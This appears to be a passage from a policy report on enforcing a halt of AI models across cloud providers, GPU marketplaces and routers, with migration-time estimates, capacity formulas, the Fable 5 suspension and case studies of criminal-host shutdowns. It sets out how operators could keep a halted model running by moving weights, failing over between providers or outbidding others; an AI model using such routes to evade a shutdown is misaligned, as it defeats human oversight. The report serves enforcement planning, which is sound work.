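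The marketplace can still help by giving inspectors its records as a starting point. These should include the host's verified identity, the payment details and the machine's last internet address. Customers see much less. Nanos, Nishball and Patel report in *Vast.ai* that they rented a machine in Czechia and had to guess at its owner from the internet address, because the platform disclosed only the country. One national police force could manage a list of Vast.ai's roughly 350 hosts, but it would need another government's help with machines abroad.

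A broker such as Shadeform has even less control over the hardware than a marketplace does. It can close its customers' access, but only the cloud company that operates the machine can switch it off. According to SourceForge, a software directory, Shadeform can launch a machine either in the customer's own cloud account or in one that Shadeform manages. A customer with their own account can carry on without Shadeform. If Shadeform manages the account, the cloud company may not know who the real customer is, and an investigator would need information from both companies.

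### What platforms know about their customers

Marketplaces seem to check hosts more carefully than customers. Vast.ai and Runpod both require hosts to verify their identity. Vast.ai advertises three steps for customers (add credit, search for a GPU and launch it) and doesn't mention an identity check. Nanos and colleagues found that customers could pay by card or through the cryptocurrency services Coinbase and Crypto.com. Investigators could often trace these payments to a person, but they may not have time to do so in an emergency.

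In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers and foreign resellers of their services to verify the identity of foreign customers. They would have to ask every customer for enough information to tell who is foreign. Providers would also have to report foreign customers who used their services to train large models that could assist cyberattacks.

The proposal's legal basis has since weakened. Its identity checks come from an order President Trump signed in January 2021, but its reporting requirement for AI training comes from President Biden's 2023 AI order, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The department had not issued a final rule by mid-2025. Unless it has done so since, American marketplaces can largely decide how closely to check ordinary customers, though export rules impose some separate duties.

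*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies renting out computing power should secure AI systems, keep records for governments, verify what customers are doing and act against those who break the rules. It argues that providers could do much of this without reading customers' data, because information they mostly already have can show how much computation a job has used and whether it is large-scale training or inference.

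This would work better for a large training run than for a small rental. Eight GPUs running a banned model may look exactly like eight GPUs running a permitted one, because the amount and type of computation can be the same. A customer could also split the work among several marketplaces so that none of them would see the total.

Sara Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. She is criticizing compute thresholds in general, but her objection also applies to any scheme that singles out customers by how much computation they use. Cloud industry groups warned that the checks in the Commerce proposal would be expensive and would drive foreign customers to providers outside the United States. Heim and colleagues consider international adoption essential, and they acknowledge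 that balancing oversight against customers' privacy is difficult.

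## How fast a running model can move to another provider

If a cloud company or marketplace stops a customer's job, the customer can try to restart it with another provider. How much of this displacement happens depends on how quickly a model can restart elsewhere and how much spare hardware the remaining providers have.

### The steps of a move

A model service that loses its provider has to notice the loss, find free GPUs, fetch the software image (a ready-made package of the programs that run the model), copy the weights, load them into GPU memory and redirect its users. If it takes these steps one after another, the total time is their sum:

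T = notice + find + software + copy + load + redirect

A model with 1.05 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), each stored in 8 bits, takes up about 1.05 terabytes. Copying it takes about 2 hours 20 minutes over a connection of 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s), 14 minutes at 10 Gbit/s and 84 seconds at 100 Gbit/s.

Two measurements give a rough idea of how long the other slow steps take. *SkyServe* (Mao, Xia and colleagues, 2024) reports that it took 183 seconds to obtain a machine from Amazon's cloud, with the software already installed, and start a small model on it. *InstantInfer* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) found that models with more than 400 billion parameters take around 300 seconds to start once the machine is running and the weights are in its storage system.

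| Step | At 10 Gbit/s | At 100 Gbit/s | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the loss | 1 min | 1 min | Assumption |
| Find free GPUs | Unknown | Unknown | Depends on the market |
| Start the machines and fetch the software | 3 min | 3 min | Roughly as in Mao and colleagues |
| Copy the weights | 14 min | 1.4 min | Calculation |
| Load the weights and start the model | 5 min | 5 min | Yuan and colleagues |
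| Redirect users | 1 min | 1 min | Assumption |
| Total | 24 min plus the search | 11.4 min plus the search | |

On the slower connection, copying the weights takes more than half of the total time. A provider that already stores the weights, as it might for a popular open-weight model, skips that step and could have the model running in about ten minutes. An authority that contacts providers one at a time would therefore have only minutes to reach the next one. A closed model cannot move unless somebody supplies its weights.

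These times matter mainly in an emergency. If governments announce a halt a month ahead, even the slowest of these moves can finish in time, and the operator's main remaining problem is finding GPUs.

### Measured start-up times

Most research on model start-up comes from companies and universities that want to share GPUs among many models and load each one only when somebody asks for it. Engineers call this kind of loading a cold start. ServerlessLLM, a system from 2024, shortened cold starts by keeping model weights in each server's memory and on its local disks. The further gains reported for its successors are large, but they depend heavily on the baseline. According to the survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), the successor FlashServe is up to 49 times as fast as loading weights from Amazon's remote storage, but only 3.3 times as fast as ServerlessLLM.

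Yuan and colleagues measured complete start-ups, which took around 50 seconds for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, 160 seconds for models with about 70 billion, and 300 seconds for the largest. Much of the difference comes from reading the weights, which took 162 of 236 seconds for one model with 235 billion parameters. Their system runs several steps at once and reads the weights in larger blocks. On servers with eight Nvidia H20 GPUs and very fast storage, it produced a first answer 3.2 to 7.2 times as quickly as the standard programs. A fivefold improvement would take four minutes off the example, leaving 20 minutes on the slower connection.

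In *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that small models, by contrast, spent little of their startup time loading weights. Models with 1 to 14 billion parameters took 57 to 85 seconds to start, and loading the weights accounted for only 5 to 11 per cent of that. Most of the rest went on compiling the model for the GPU, working out how much memory to reserve, and starting the software. Model size explains part of the difference, but the tests were also set up differently. Yuan and colleagues let every program reuse code compiled during an earlier start, while Kim and colleagues used servers that had never run the model. A new provider's servers may well not have run it either, so the five minutes in the table could be too low.

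Kim and colleagues then cut the start-up time to between 11 and 21 seconds by letting servers reuse each other's results through a shared pool of memory. The servers must belong to the same cluster. The first one still has to do most of the start-up work, so the method would speed up a provider's later copies of a model much more than its first.

Software updates can also change these figures greatly. Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Ice*, started the same model on an H100 with nine releases of vLLM, a widely used program for running models. The releases spanned about 18 months, and the slowest took more than four times as long to start the model as the fastest. The tests left out remote storage, network transfers and container launch, all of which a move to another company is likely to involve.

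*FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest in size to the example, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro. That model has 1.6 trillion parameters but takes up only 805 gigabytes because it stores most of them in fewer than 8 bits each. Standard software took 117 seconds to load the weights from disk on one of Nvidia's GB300 systems. At that rate, the example's 1.05 terabytes would take about two and a half minutes, within the five minutes allowed for the whole start-up. FlashBoot's software took only 2.1 seconds, but that excludes the roughly one minute a separate program needs to read the weights from disk in advance.

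Transfers inside a single cluster can be even faster. *fabric-lib* (2025) reports moving the weights of Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, from 256 GPUs to 128 others in 1.2 seconds. *Miles v0.1* (2026) reports 7.2 seconds for a similar transfer, down from 53. Copying the example model to another company at 10 Gbit/s takes about 700 times as long as the 1.2-second transfer. Faster transfers inside clusters don't help much when the connection between providers is slow.

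### Finding free GPUs

Finding free GPUs could easily take longer than all the other steps together. Cloud companies rent out spare capacity at a discount as "spot" machines, which they can take back at short notice. The availability of these machines is one indication of how much hardware is free. In one of the records that Mao and colleagues analysed, an entire Amazon region had no spot GPUs available 33 per cent of the time.

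More recent figures are worse for the most powerful chips. For *ShuntServe*, Jeong, Song and colleagues (2026) monitored one Amazon region for six days in March 2026. Spot H100s were available less than 29 per cent of the time, and the newer B200s were never available. Less powerful GPUs were often easier to get.

Customers have a better chance of finding a machine if they search more widely. *SkyNomad* (2026) tracked spot machines with a single H100 in 13 Google Cloud regions and found capacity in at least one region at almost any time. Mao and colleagues reported in 2024 that customers willing to pay full price could typically find a machine by searching several regions and clouds. But both findings reflect normal conditions, when regions rarely run short together. A halt could remove capacity in many regions on the same day, and all the displaced customers would then be searching at once.

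A service can survive repeated losses of machines if replacements are available. Jeong and colleagues ran a model with 70 billion parameters on 24 GPUs of three types and simulated 50 minutes of frequent interruptions taken from their record. With no special handling, the service completed 0.85 requests per second, compared with 1.23 on machines that Amazon could not take back. It reached 1.12 when it prepared replacements while the old machines were still running and resumed interrupted requests on the new ones. The service could prepare early because Amazon gives a short warning before taking a machine back, and an unannounced shutdown would give no such warning.

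### Agents, private data and fine-tuned models

Restarting the model restores a service only if the new copy has everything the users need. A simple chat service is the easiest case, because the application can send the whole conversation with each request, which lets any copy of the model answer. Even then, a sudden stop destroys the temporary working data that the GPU holds while it produces an answer. Jeong and colleagues built a system that sends the conversation and the unfinished answer to another machine, which recalculates the working data and continues.

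An AI agent, which carries out a task over many steps using software tools, may also depend on files it has changed, services it has logged in to and programs it has left half finished. If all of this is on the halted provider's machines, restarting the model elsewhere does not restore it. An agent that resumes from an old backup might also repeat something it has already done, such as sending a payment. None of the systems described above transfers an agent's files or logins, so their timings cover only part of moving an agent.

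Private data can take far longer to copy than the model. A company with 100 terabytes of records would need about 22 hours to copy them at 10 Gbit/s. Holger Mueller of Constellation Research told Kulp that moving a training job to another cloud is a nuisance if capacity is available, but that moving an operational data store together with its AI is worse. Gartner's Mark McDonald advised customers to find out how easily they can get their data out, and to practise switching providers. A business can avoid most of the delay by running its most important work on two providers in parallel, but Greg Clark of the IT supplier GDT said this can be very expensive.

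Fine-tuned models, which a customer has adapted with further training, may be harder to move. Another provider can download a popular open-weight model from a public site, but the only copy of a fine-tuned version may be on the machines that the halt switches off. In that case, whether the customer can save it depends on how much warning they get. Amazon tries to give two minutes' notice before it takes back a spot machine, while Google and Microsoft give 30 seconds. Two minutes at 10 Gbit/s is enough to copy 150 gigabytes, which would cover many smaller models but only a seventh of the example model.

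### How much work the remaining providers could absorb

Even if every customer could move in ten minutes, they could not all move at once, because the remaining providers have only so many free GPUs. Suppose a share h of all GPU capacity stops, and providers were using a share u of their GPUs beforehand. The displaced work then amounts to hu. The remaining providers hold 1 − h of the capacity and have a share 1 − u of it free, so the share of the displaced work they can absorb is:

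(1 − h)(1 − u) / (hu)

If the result is more than 1, all the displaced work fits. This happens whenever h is smaller than 1 − u, so with 80 per cent of GPUs in use, a halt covering less than 20 per cent of capacity might stop nothing for long. Larger halts are very different:

| Capacity halted | Absorbed if 60% was in use | Absorbed if 80% was in use | Absorbed if 95% was in use |
|---|---|---|---|
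| 10% | All | All | 47% |
| 20% | All | All | 21% |
| 50% | 67% | 25% | 5% |
| 90% | 7% | 3% | 0.6% |

This is encouraging for a halt that aims to cut total computing power. With 90 per cent of capacity halted and 80 per cent previously in use, filling every remaining GPU would leave only an eighth of the original work running.

The limit does little to help stop every copy of a model. In the earlier example, about a million rental GPUs were left after 90 per cent of the rental market had stopped. If a fifth of them were idle, those 200,000 would be enough for 12,500 copies of a model that needs 16 GPUs. Most displaced customers would find no free GPUs, but a few determined ones still could.

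The formula treats all GPUs as interchangeable, which they aren't. Some have too little memory for a large model or lack fast connections to other GPUs. Mixing different types also takes work, because the slowest GPU can hold up the rest. Jeong and colleagues gave each type in their mixed cluster a suitable share of the model and got up to 1.42 times the output of a standard system. They first had to spend 17 minutes measuring the three types because published specifications were unreliable; one type, Nvidia's L4, reached less than half of its official speed. Providers can absorb less of the displaced work if their hardware doesn't suit it.

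The formula also assumes that all providers are equally busy. If halted providers had been using 80 per cent of their GPUs and the remaining providers only 50 per cent, the remaining providers could absorb about 7 per cent of the work displaced by a 90 per cent halt, instead of 3 per cent.

Rental figures can understate how much GPU capacity is spare, because a customer may rent a GPU all day and use it for an hour. In records from four cloud and AI organisations, Kabakibo and colleagues found that requests at the busiest times were 2 to 20 times the average. A service that rents enough GPUs for its peak would therefore use half of them or fewer on average. At quieter times, though not at its peak, it could take on extra work without renting more GPUs, even if every GPU on the market was already rented.

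### Spare capacity and higher prices

The 80 per cent figure is only an illustration, because no reliable measure of use covers the whole market. Most reports from 2026 suggest that little capacity was free. In April, The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* reported that renting one of Nvidia's latest Blackwell GPUs cost $4.08 an hour, up 48 per cent in two months. Anthropic had so many outages that some business customers moved to other providers, and OpenAI decided to close its Sora video app partly to free computing power for other products. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026), Vlad Galabov of the research firm Omdia blamed the compute shortage on a lack of power, memory and chip-making capacity.

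Even the largest companies could not always get the computing capacity they wanted. AI Central's *Sold Out* (2026) reported in July that Google could not supply as much access to its Gemini models as Meta wanted to buy. Google was paying SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs to fill a gap. That is about $11.50 per GPU per hour, nearly three times the Blackwell price in April, although the two prices may not cover the same chips or services.

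The shortage continued into November. Clark told Kulp that customers could not safely assume they would find replacement capacity if their neocloud failed. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations* reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman saw supply lagging behind demand in the short term, even as he warned chip makers against counting on the same future orders. Lisa Su, head of the chip maker AMD, also said demand was outpacing supply, though she has an interest in saying so.

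Customers have already reserved much of the neoclouds' future capacity. According to IT-Online, Anthropic committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda in 2026. Unused chips may not help either. The Daily Upside's *Another Neocloud Meltdown Means Little to Big Tech’s Big Plans* reported that Amazon had billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs in warehouses, partly because it lacked the power to run them. Spare capacity may grow in 2027, when the industry expects to add about 51 gigawatts of data-centre capacity outside China, roughly double the 2026 figure, but that depends on how fast demand grows.

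A lack of idle GPUs would not stop displaced customers from outbidding existing ones. If they pushed out a share p of the work already running on the remaining GPUs, the share absorbed would become:

(1 − h)(1 − u + pu) / (hu)

If a halt shut down 90 per cent of capacity, and 80 per cent had been in use, the remaining providers could absorb about 3 per cent of the halted work. That share would rise to about 8 per cent if they pushed out half of their existing work, and to 14 per cent if they pushed out all of it. Nobody knows how far prices would have to rise for the halted work to displace it.

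If an operator outbid other customers for GPUs, those on interruptible rentals, such as Vast.ai's, would probably lose theirs first, and companies with multi-year contracts last. Outbidding does not increase the total amount of computing, so it makes little difference to a halt that aims to reduce that total. But if the halt aims to stop a particular model, a well-funded operator could keep the model running by displacing students, small companies and others doing permitted work.

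All these calculations assume that the halted GPUs are off, which an order covering only AI developers would not ensure. Suppose 80 per cent of all GPUs are in use and the developers responsible for half of that work stop. That would free 40 per cent of all GPUs, raising the idle share from 20 to 60 per cent. Other customers could then restart all of the stopped work by renting two-thirds of the idle GPUs.

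## Routers, resellers and automatic failover between AI services

Moving a model to new hardware takes minutes even when GPUs are available. Customers of a popular open-weight model can often skip the move, because several companies already run that model and sell access to it. If one company stops serving it, a router can send the customer's next request to another, and the customer may notice only a short delay.

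### How a router handles a request

According to OpenRouter, an online routing service, a router chooses a model, chooses a provider to run it, spreads requests across providers, and decides what to try after an error. Customers can name the model and leave the rest to the router.

By default, OpenRouter favours providers that have had no significant outage in the last 30 seconds. It chooses among those at random, weighting each by one over the square of its price. In the company's own example, three providers charge $1, $2 and $3 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and the $2 provider has just had trouble. The other two have weights of 1 and 1/9, so the $1 provider gets about nine requests out of ten. If it fails, the router tries the $3 provider, then the $2 one. Customers can exclude providers or give priority to those that have recently been fast.

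The router tries another provider when one doesn't answer, returns a server error or rejects the request because it has too many. It sends a badly formed request straight back to the customer, and it treats a nonsensical answer as a success if the provider labels it as one.

LiteLLM is a router that organisations can run on their own servers. In one example from LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)*, the software waits 10 seconds for an answer, retries three times and then switches to a backup. If a provider stops responding, the customer therefore waits about 40 seconds, plus any pauses between attempts, before the software tries the backup. After more than three failures, the software avoids that copy of the model for 30 seconds so that later requests aren't delayed. It can also retry in a different region, according to LiteLLM's *Router*.

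Engineers built automatic failover to handle breakdowns, but routers would respond in much the same way to a provider that shut down to obey a halt order. If an order stopped nine of the ten companies running an open-weight model, routers would send all the requests to the tenth without anyone deciding to defy the halt. The tenth company would soon run out of spare GPUs and turn requests away, so most customers would still lose the service.

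### The same model or a different one

When a model is halted at one provider, only failover to another provider of the same model keeps it running. OpenRouter enables this failover by default, and so does a competing service, according to Infron AI's *Provider Routing & Selection*.

Failover to a different model is optional on OpenRouter, because it changes what the customer gets. The customer supplies a list of models in order of preference. The router goes through the list once, and if every model fails, it returns the last error. Each response identifies the model that produced it, and the customer pays that model's price.

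If authorities have stopped one dangerous model, they would probably welcome its users moving to a permitted one. If they are trying to cut total computing power, switching undoes part of the cut because the substitute also needs GPUs. The effect of switching is harder to predict when a halt covers a whole class of models, since the customer's second choice may belong to the same class and work only until its own providers comply.

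Changing models is often easy. Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth* notes that DeepSeek's models accept requests in a format compatible with OpenAI's, so a customer can switch without much reprogramming. However, some services return a model's reasoning in encrypted form, and LiteLLM warns that a different provider cannot decrypt it. LiteLLM removes the unreadable part, and the new provider's model has to reason afresh. An AI agent could therefore lose part of its reasoning halfway through a task, even if the new provider runs the same model.

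A router will try another provider if a halted one returns a general server error, but it passes some other errors straight back to the customer. Authorities could ask providers to return a specific error meaning that the model has been withdrawn, and ask router companies to treat it as final. This would help only with companies willing to cooperate, but it would prevent requests from moving to other providers by accident.

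### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Routers also offer closed models from more than one provider, typically the developer and the cloud companies it has licensed. If one provider stops serving a model, the router can send requests to the others, but not if the developer withdraws the model from all of them.

The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 tested this. Anthropic reported in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, three days after releasing the model. Anthropic then asked Amazon to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to an Amazon notice copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). The notice is timestamped 01:26 on 13 June. If that is UTC, Amazon posted it about four hours after Anthropic received the order.

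Resellers followed quickly. GitHub suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its AI programming assistant, the same day (GitHub, 2026). APIYI, which supplied the model through Amazon's cloud, announced its own pause about five hours after the order (*claude-fable-5 supply paused*, 2026). All these companies kept Anthropic's other available models running. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) reported that Microsoft's cloud also lost Fable 5 and that sessions already in progress began to fail.

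During the pause, APIYI's customers received a general server error with a suggestion to try again. The message also showed that the software had already tried to reach the model on Amazon's cloud three times, the maximum allowed. A router would normally respond to such an error by trying another provider, but Anthropic and its licensed clouds were all cut off, so no official provider was left.

Access returned through the same companies. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the suspension. Anthropic restored the model on its own services on 1 July, as it had promised in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). GitHub announced the model's return to Copilot that day, in a post that traeai (2026) reproduced, and Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026)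 confirmed that it worked on Amazon's cloud.

Two ordinary faults in July showed the same dependence on model suppliers. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) reports four and a half hours of errors on 16 July. An average of 1.4 per cent of requests failed, with a peak of about 31 per cent. GitHub traced the fault to the company supplying the model, and service recovered only after that company fixed it. Copilot users could avoid the errors by choosing another model. Two weeks later, GitHub again blamed a supplier for errors, in *Copilot model Claude Fable 5 experiencing elevated errors* (2026).

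The Fable 5 suspension is good evidence that a developer can stop official resale of a closed model within hours, but it was a fairly easy case. The model had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses depended on it, and Anthropic and its partners cooperated even though Anthropic disagreed with the order. A halt might take longer if the model had been in use for years or if a licensed host were in a country that opposed the halt.

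Unofficial resellers and people using stolen access keys (codes that identify paying customers) also send their requests to machines run by the developer or a licensed host. When those machines stop serving the model, this access ends too, and only someone with a copy of the weights could keep running the model.

Unofficial access is a bigger problem when a halt applies to only some customers. In June, Anthropic could not identify the foreign nationals among its users, and a developer may know even less about users who go through a reseller. For Fable 5, Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and GitHub told Copilot customers that this also applied to them. Customers can also refuse to use resellers. Nous Research, which makes software for running AI agents, gives example settings that allow only OpenAI and Anthropic to serve their own closed models.

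### Where the traffic went

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026) used OpenRouter's data to look for signs that customers had moved to other developers. It measured how much text customers sent to each developer's models, in trillions of tokens per week. The table includes Anthropic's volumes. Where the analysis gives no figure, the volume is calculated from Anthropic's share.

| Week in June 2026 | Total | Anthropic's share | Anthropic's volume | GLM's share |
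|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 (before release) | 24 | 19.1% | 4.6 | 0% |
| 9–15 (release and suspension) | 29 | 20.7% | 6.0 | 0% |
| 16–22 | 32 | 17.7% | 5.7 | 4.7% |
| 23–29 | 32 | 17.6% | 5.6 | 6.7% |

According to the analysis, GLM, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.ai, took most of the share Anthropic lost. But Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 and 17 June, and the new model would probably have attracted customers even if Fable 5 had stayed available.

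The zeros for GLM also appear to be wrong. The same analysis puts the older GLM-5.1 at about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, nearly 2 per cent of all traffic. The weekly shares seem to count only GLM-5.2, which exaggerates GLM's growth.

Anthropic's volume fell by only about 5 per cent after the week of the suspension. The remaining volume was all for its other models, and was still more than a fifth higher than before the release of Fable 5. On this evidence, the halt stopped one model but barely reduced the AI work passing through OpenRouter, which grew over the month.

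The daily figures give little evidence of large-scale automatic failover from Fable 5 to GLM. If routers had made that switch, GLM-5.1's traffic should have jumped on 13 June, the first full day of the suspension, but it fell that day, a Saturday, to about 42 billion tokens. It then rose to 232 billion on 16 June and 346 billion on 17 June, as GLM-5.2 came out. The analysis had no logs showing whether software or people made these later switches. Automatic failover to other models, including Anthropic's own, could have happened without appearing in these figures.

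### OpenAI and Cursor

A developer can also cut off one reseller and keep selling the model elsewhere. Cursor is a programming tool that lets users choose among AI models. SpaceX agreed in June 2026 to buy the company behind it for $60 billion in shares and completed the purchase in August, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models*.

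On 28 August, OpenAI announced that it would wind down its contract with Cursor. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It proposed ending access on 12 November, giving Cursor 76 days' notice, the longest the contract provided. It would supply no new models in the meantime. Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder, responded that his team was talking to OpenAI to resolve the dispute.

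Under this plan, Cursor users could still use OpenAI's models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* explains that they could connect their own OpenAI accounts to Cursor's chat and agent functions, but not to functions such as autocomplete and background agents. They could also install OpenAI's own programming assistant inside Cursor. Either way, their requests would go to OpenAI without relying on Cursor's contract.

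Many users might not need to do either. Truell put OpenAI's share of Cursor's traffic at about 5 per cent. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reported that Anthropic planned to provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor. Cutting off a reseller therefore does little to halt a model that its developer still sells directly, and a competing developer may be ready to supply a replacement.

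### Routers as a point of control

Sacra describes two kinds of router business. OpenRouter is a marketplace that takes a fee of about 5 per cent, while companies such as Kong sell routing software for businesses to use internally. A government can order a marketplace to block a model for all its customers at once, but organisations that use internal software each have to set the block separately. The total number of routers is hard to establish because any company can install one.

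The public marketplaces are easier to find, and OpenRouter is a large one. *Quantitative Analysis* tracked 446 models on it. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) found that traffic had grown elevenfold in the year to April 2026, and that Chinese developers of open-weight models received more than half of the traffic it tracked. According to the investor Tunguz, six models accounted for 80 per cent of the volume in one week of August. Blocking a few popular models on OpenRouter could therefore affect a lot of traffic, much of it to open-weight models that no developer can recall.

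OpenRouter is a poor guide to AI use as a whole. OpenAI received less than 5 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic in June, no doubt partly because many of OpenAI's customers deal with the company directly. Customers can also deal directly with the companies that run open-weight models.

Blocking a named model is technically simple for a marketplace, because the router has to know which model each customer wants. GitHub and APIYI both withdrew Fable 5 in June without interrupting their other Claude models. But a provider might evade the block by offering the same open-weight model under another name. The marketplace would have to check what its providers were running, or rely on them to report it honestly.

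Routers could also help investigators. OpenRouter tracks response times, errors and availability for all its providers in real time and keeps an activity log for each customer. Its records could show which companies were still running a banned model and which accounts were using it. LiteLLM records the model each customer requested, the model that answered and the number of failover attempts. These records belong to whichever organisation runs the software, so an investigator would first have to know about that organisation.

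Blocking a model at the router leaves the providers' GPUs running, and customers who have accounts with those providers can still contact them directly. They can do the same during a router outage, such as the one in August 2025, when a database fault took OpenRouter's routing service down for about 50 minutes. A block also stops the flow of information about who is running the model, so authorities would do better to get the list of providers from the router before telling it to block the model.

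## What happened when hosting companies were shut down

Nobody has yet tried to halt AI across hundreds of hosting companies, so most estimates of displacement are calculations. The best measurements of real displacement come from shutdowns of companies that host criminal activity. Police forces, governments and network companies have carried out these shutdowns since at least 2008, and researchers can often count the spam or attacks before and after.

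### McColo and the return of spam

McColo, a Californian company, rented servers to customers who included the operators of botnets. Botnets are networks of hijacked computers that take instructions from a control server and can send huge amounts of spam. Complaints to McColo achieved little. The Washington Post then showed the results of an investigation to McColo's two internet suppliers, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric (Clayton, 2009, *How much did shutting down McColo help?*). Both decided to withdraw their service, and McColo went offline on 11 November 2008.

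The McColo shutdown cut six major botnets off from their control servers. The hijacked computers still worked but no longer received instructions on what to send. According to eWeek's *Botnets Still Fighting McColo Hangover*, the security company FireEye saw more than 450,000 of them trying to contact servers that were no longer there.

Spamhaus, an anti-spam organisation, saw attempts to deliver spam fall by about 60 per cent. Other reports put the fall at between 5 and 90 per cent, and Spamhaus thinks the lowest figures came from companies that counted spam only after their blocklists had removed most of it. Clayton confirmed the fall at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers, where one filter had been rejecting up to 900,000 messages a day because they were addressed to people who didn't exist, and rejected about 50,000 a day after the disconnection.

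McColo got back online through another network company, Telia, which cancelled the connection within hours. In that time, Spamhaus saw the botnets start sending spam again.

*Spam levels recover* (Martin, 2009) reports that the longer recovery began about two weeks after the disconnection. By then, the Asprox and Rustock botnets had new control servers, according to eWeek's *Spam Levels Creep Back Up 2 Weeks After McColo Shutdown*. A third botnet, Cutwail, had never stopped sending spam and was sending more than before. Srizbi, which had once sent half of all spam, was defunct, and one expert predicted that spam would not return to its old level without it.

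He was wrong, although spam took months to recover. eWeek's *Mega-D Botnet on the Comeback* reported that spam had doubled from its low point but was still only about 40 per cent of its September level. The German email company eleven dated the full recovery to the first week of February 2009 (Dark Reading, *Eleven*, 2009), and Google dated it to the second half of March (Hines, *Google*, 2009). Recovery therefore took between 12 and 18 weeks. If spam fell by 60 per cent and climbed back steadily over that time, the disconnection prevented about four or five weeks' worth of the botnets' normal spam.

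Another host, Intercage, had gone offline less than two months before McColo, with far less effect. Spam dipped but recovered within three days as others made up the lost volume, according to Computerworld's *Spam plummets after hosting service shuttered*. An expert quoted in the article expected McColo's customers to need a few days or weeks to recover.

### The records of MaxiDed

Later criminal hosts depended less on a single network connection. Dutch and Thai police shut down one of the largest, MaxiDed, in May 2018. They arrested two men and seized databases covering more than seven years, which Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues (2019) analysed in *Platforms in Everything*.

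MaxiDed worked much like a GPU marketplace. Fourteen outside merchants listed servers they could rent from ordinary hosting companies, and MaxiDed found the customers, handled the payments and took 20 per cent. Each listing stated which kinds of abuse were allowed. The servers came from 394 hosting companies, most of which probably did not know they were supplying MaxiDed. Public records of internet addresses named a customer of the hosting company for only 24 per cent of a sample of servers, and never named MaxiDed.

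Customers bought servers from only about a fifth of the 14,931 listings that allowed abuse. Fifteen hosting companies supplied half of the servers sold for abuse, but Noroozian and colleagues think that if those fifteen had been cut off, the merchants would have moved to some of the hundreds of others.

Customers also planned for shutdowns. They paid in advance and got no refund if the hosting company cut them off, so those with the riskiest uses rented servers for a median of 31 days, compared with 91 days for ordinary servers. When a hosting company cut off one of these customers early, the customer lost a median of six days of prepaid rental.

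MaxiDed's weak point was its thin profit margin. It took in $3.4 million over the whole period and had about $280,000 left after paying its suppliers, which still had to cover staff, offices and equipment. Noroozian and colleagues therefore suggest that even a small rise in costs might put such a company out of business.

The MaxiDed study did not measure what happened to the criminal activity after the seizure, so there is no recovery time to compare with McColo's. Its claim that merchants could move their listings to another marketplace is an inference, but a plausible one, because they had invested little in MaxiDed.

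### Attack-for-hire services

Booters are services that flood a website or a home internet connection with traffic for about $10 to $20 a month. In December 2018 the FBI arrested three operators and seized 15 domain names (web addresses), which immediately took seven booters offline. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect using decoy machines that record attempted attacks and the booters' own published attack totals. Attacks fell by a third for at least ten weeks.

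*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019), a later study that included all four of the same researchers, estimates a shorter recovery after the 2018 operation, about six weeks. It used traffic data from a major internet exchange and two internet providers, and also found only a temporary reduction. One booter quickly resumed business under a new domain name.

The later study, *Assessing the Aftermath* by Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), covers a much larger operation. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domain names belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Twenty-three of the booters never returned, but 25 did, half of them within 19 hours. An operator who still had working servers could buy a new domain name and reopen the same day.

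Most customers did not follow the booters to their new sites, which received 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than the old ones. But total attacks fell by only 20 to 40 per cent and recovered in about six weeks. Two large booters that claimed more than half of all attacks had survived the operation, and new, smaller booters accounted for the recovery. The operation may have caused only part of the fall, because attacks often decline around Christmas anyway. If it caused all of it, it prevented about as many attacks as booters normally carry out in one to two and a half weeks.

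In May 2023, US authorities seized 13 more domain names from 11 booters, nine of which they had already targeted in December. All 11 returned, after a median of 42 hours, and Vu and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the number of attacks.

### Sanctions on Stark Industries

Governments can also restrict a host's finances. In 2025 the United States sanctioned three Russian hosting companies, Zservers, Aeza and Media Land, and the European Union sanctioned Stark Industries Solutions, a British-registered host it accused of supporting Russian cyberattacks and disinformation. Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* (2025) traces Stark's response through the records of RIPE, the registry that tracks who holds internet addresses in Europe. Recorded Future, a security company, sells this kind of monitoring.

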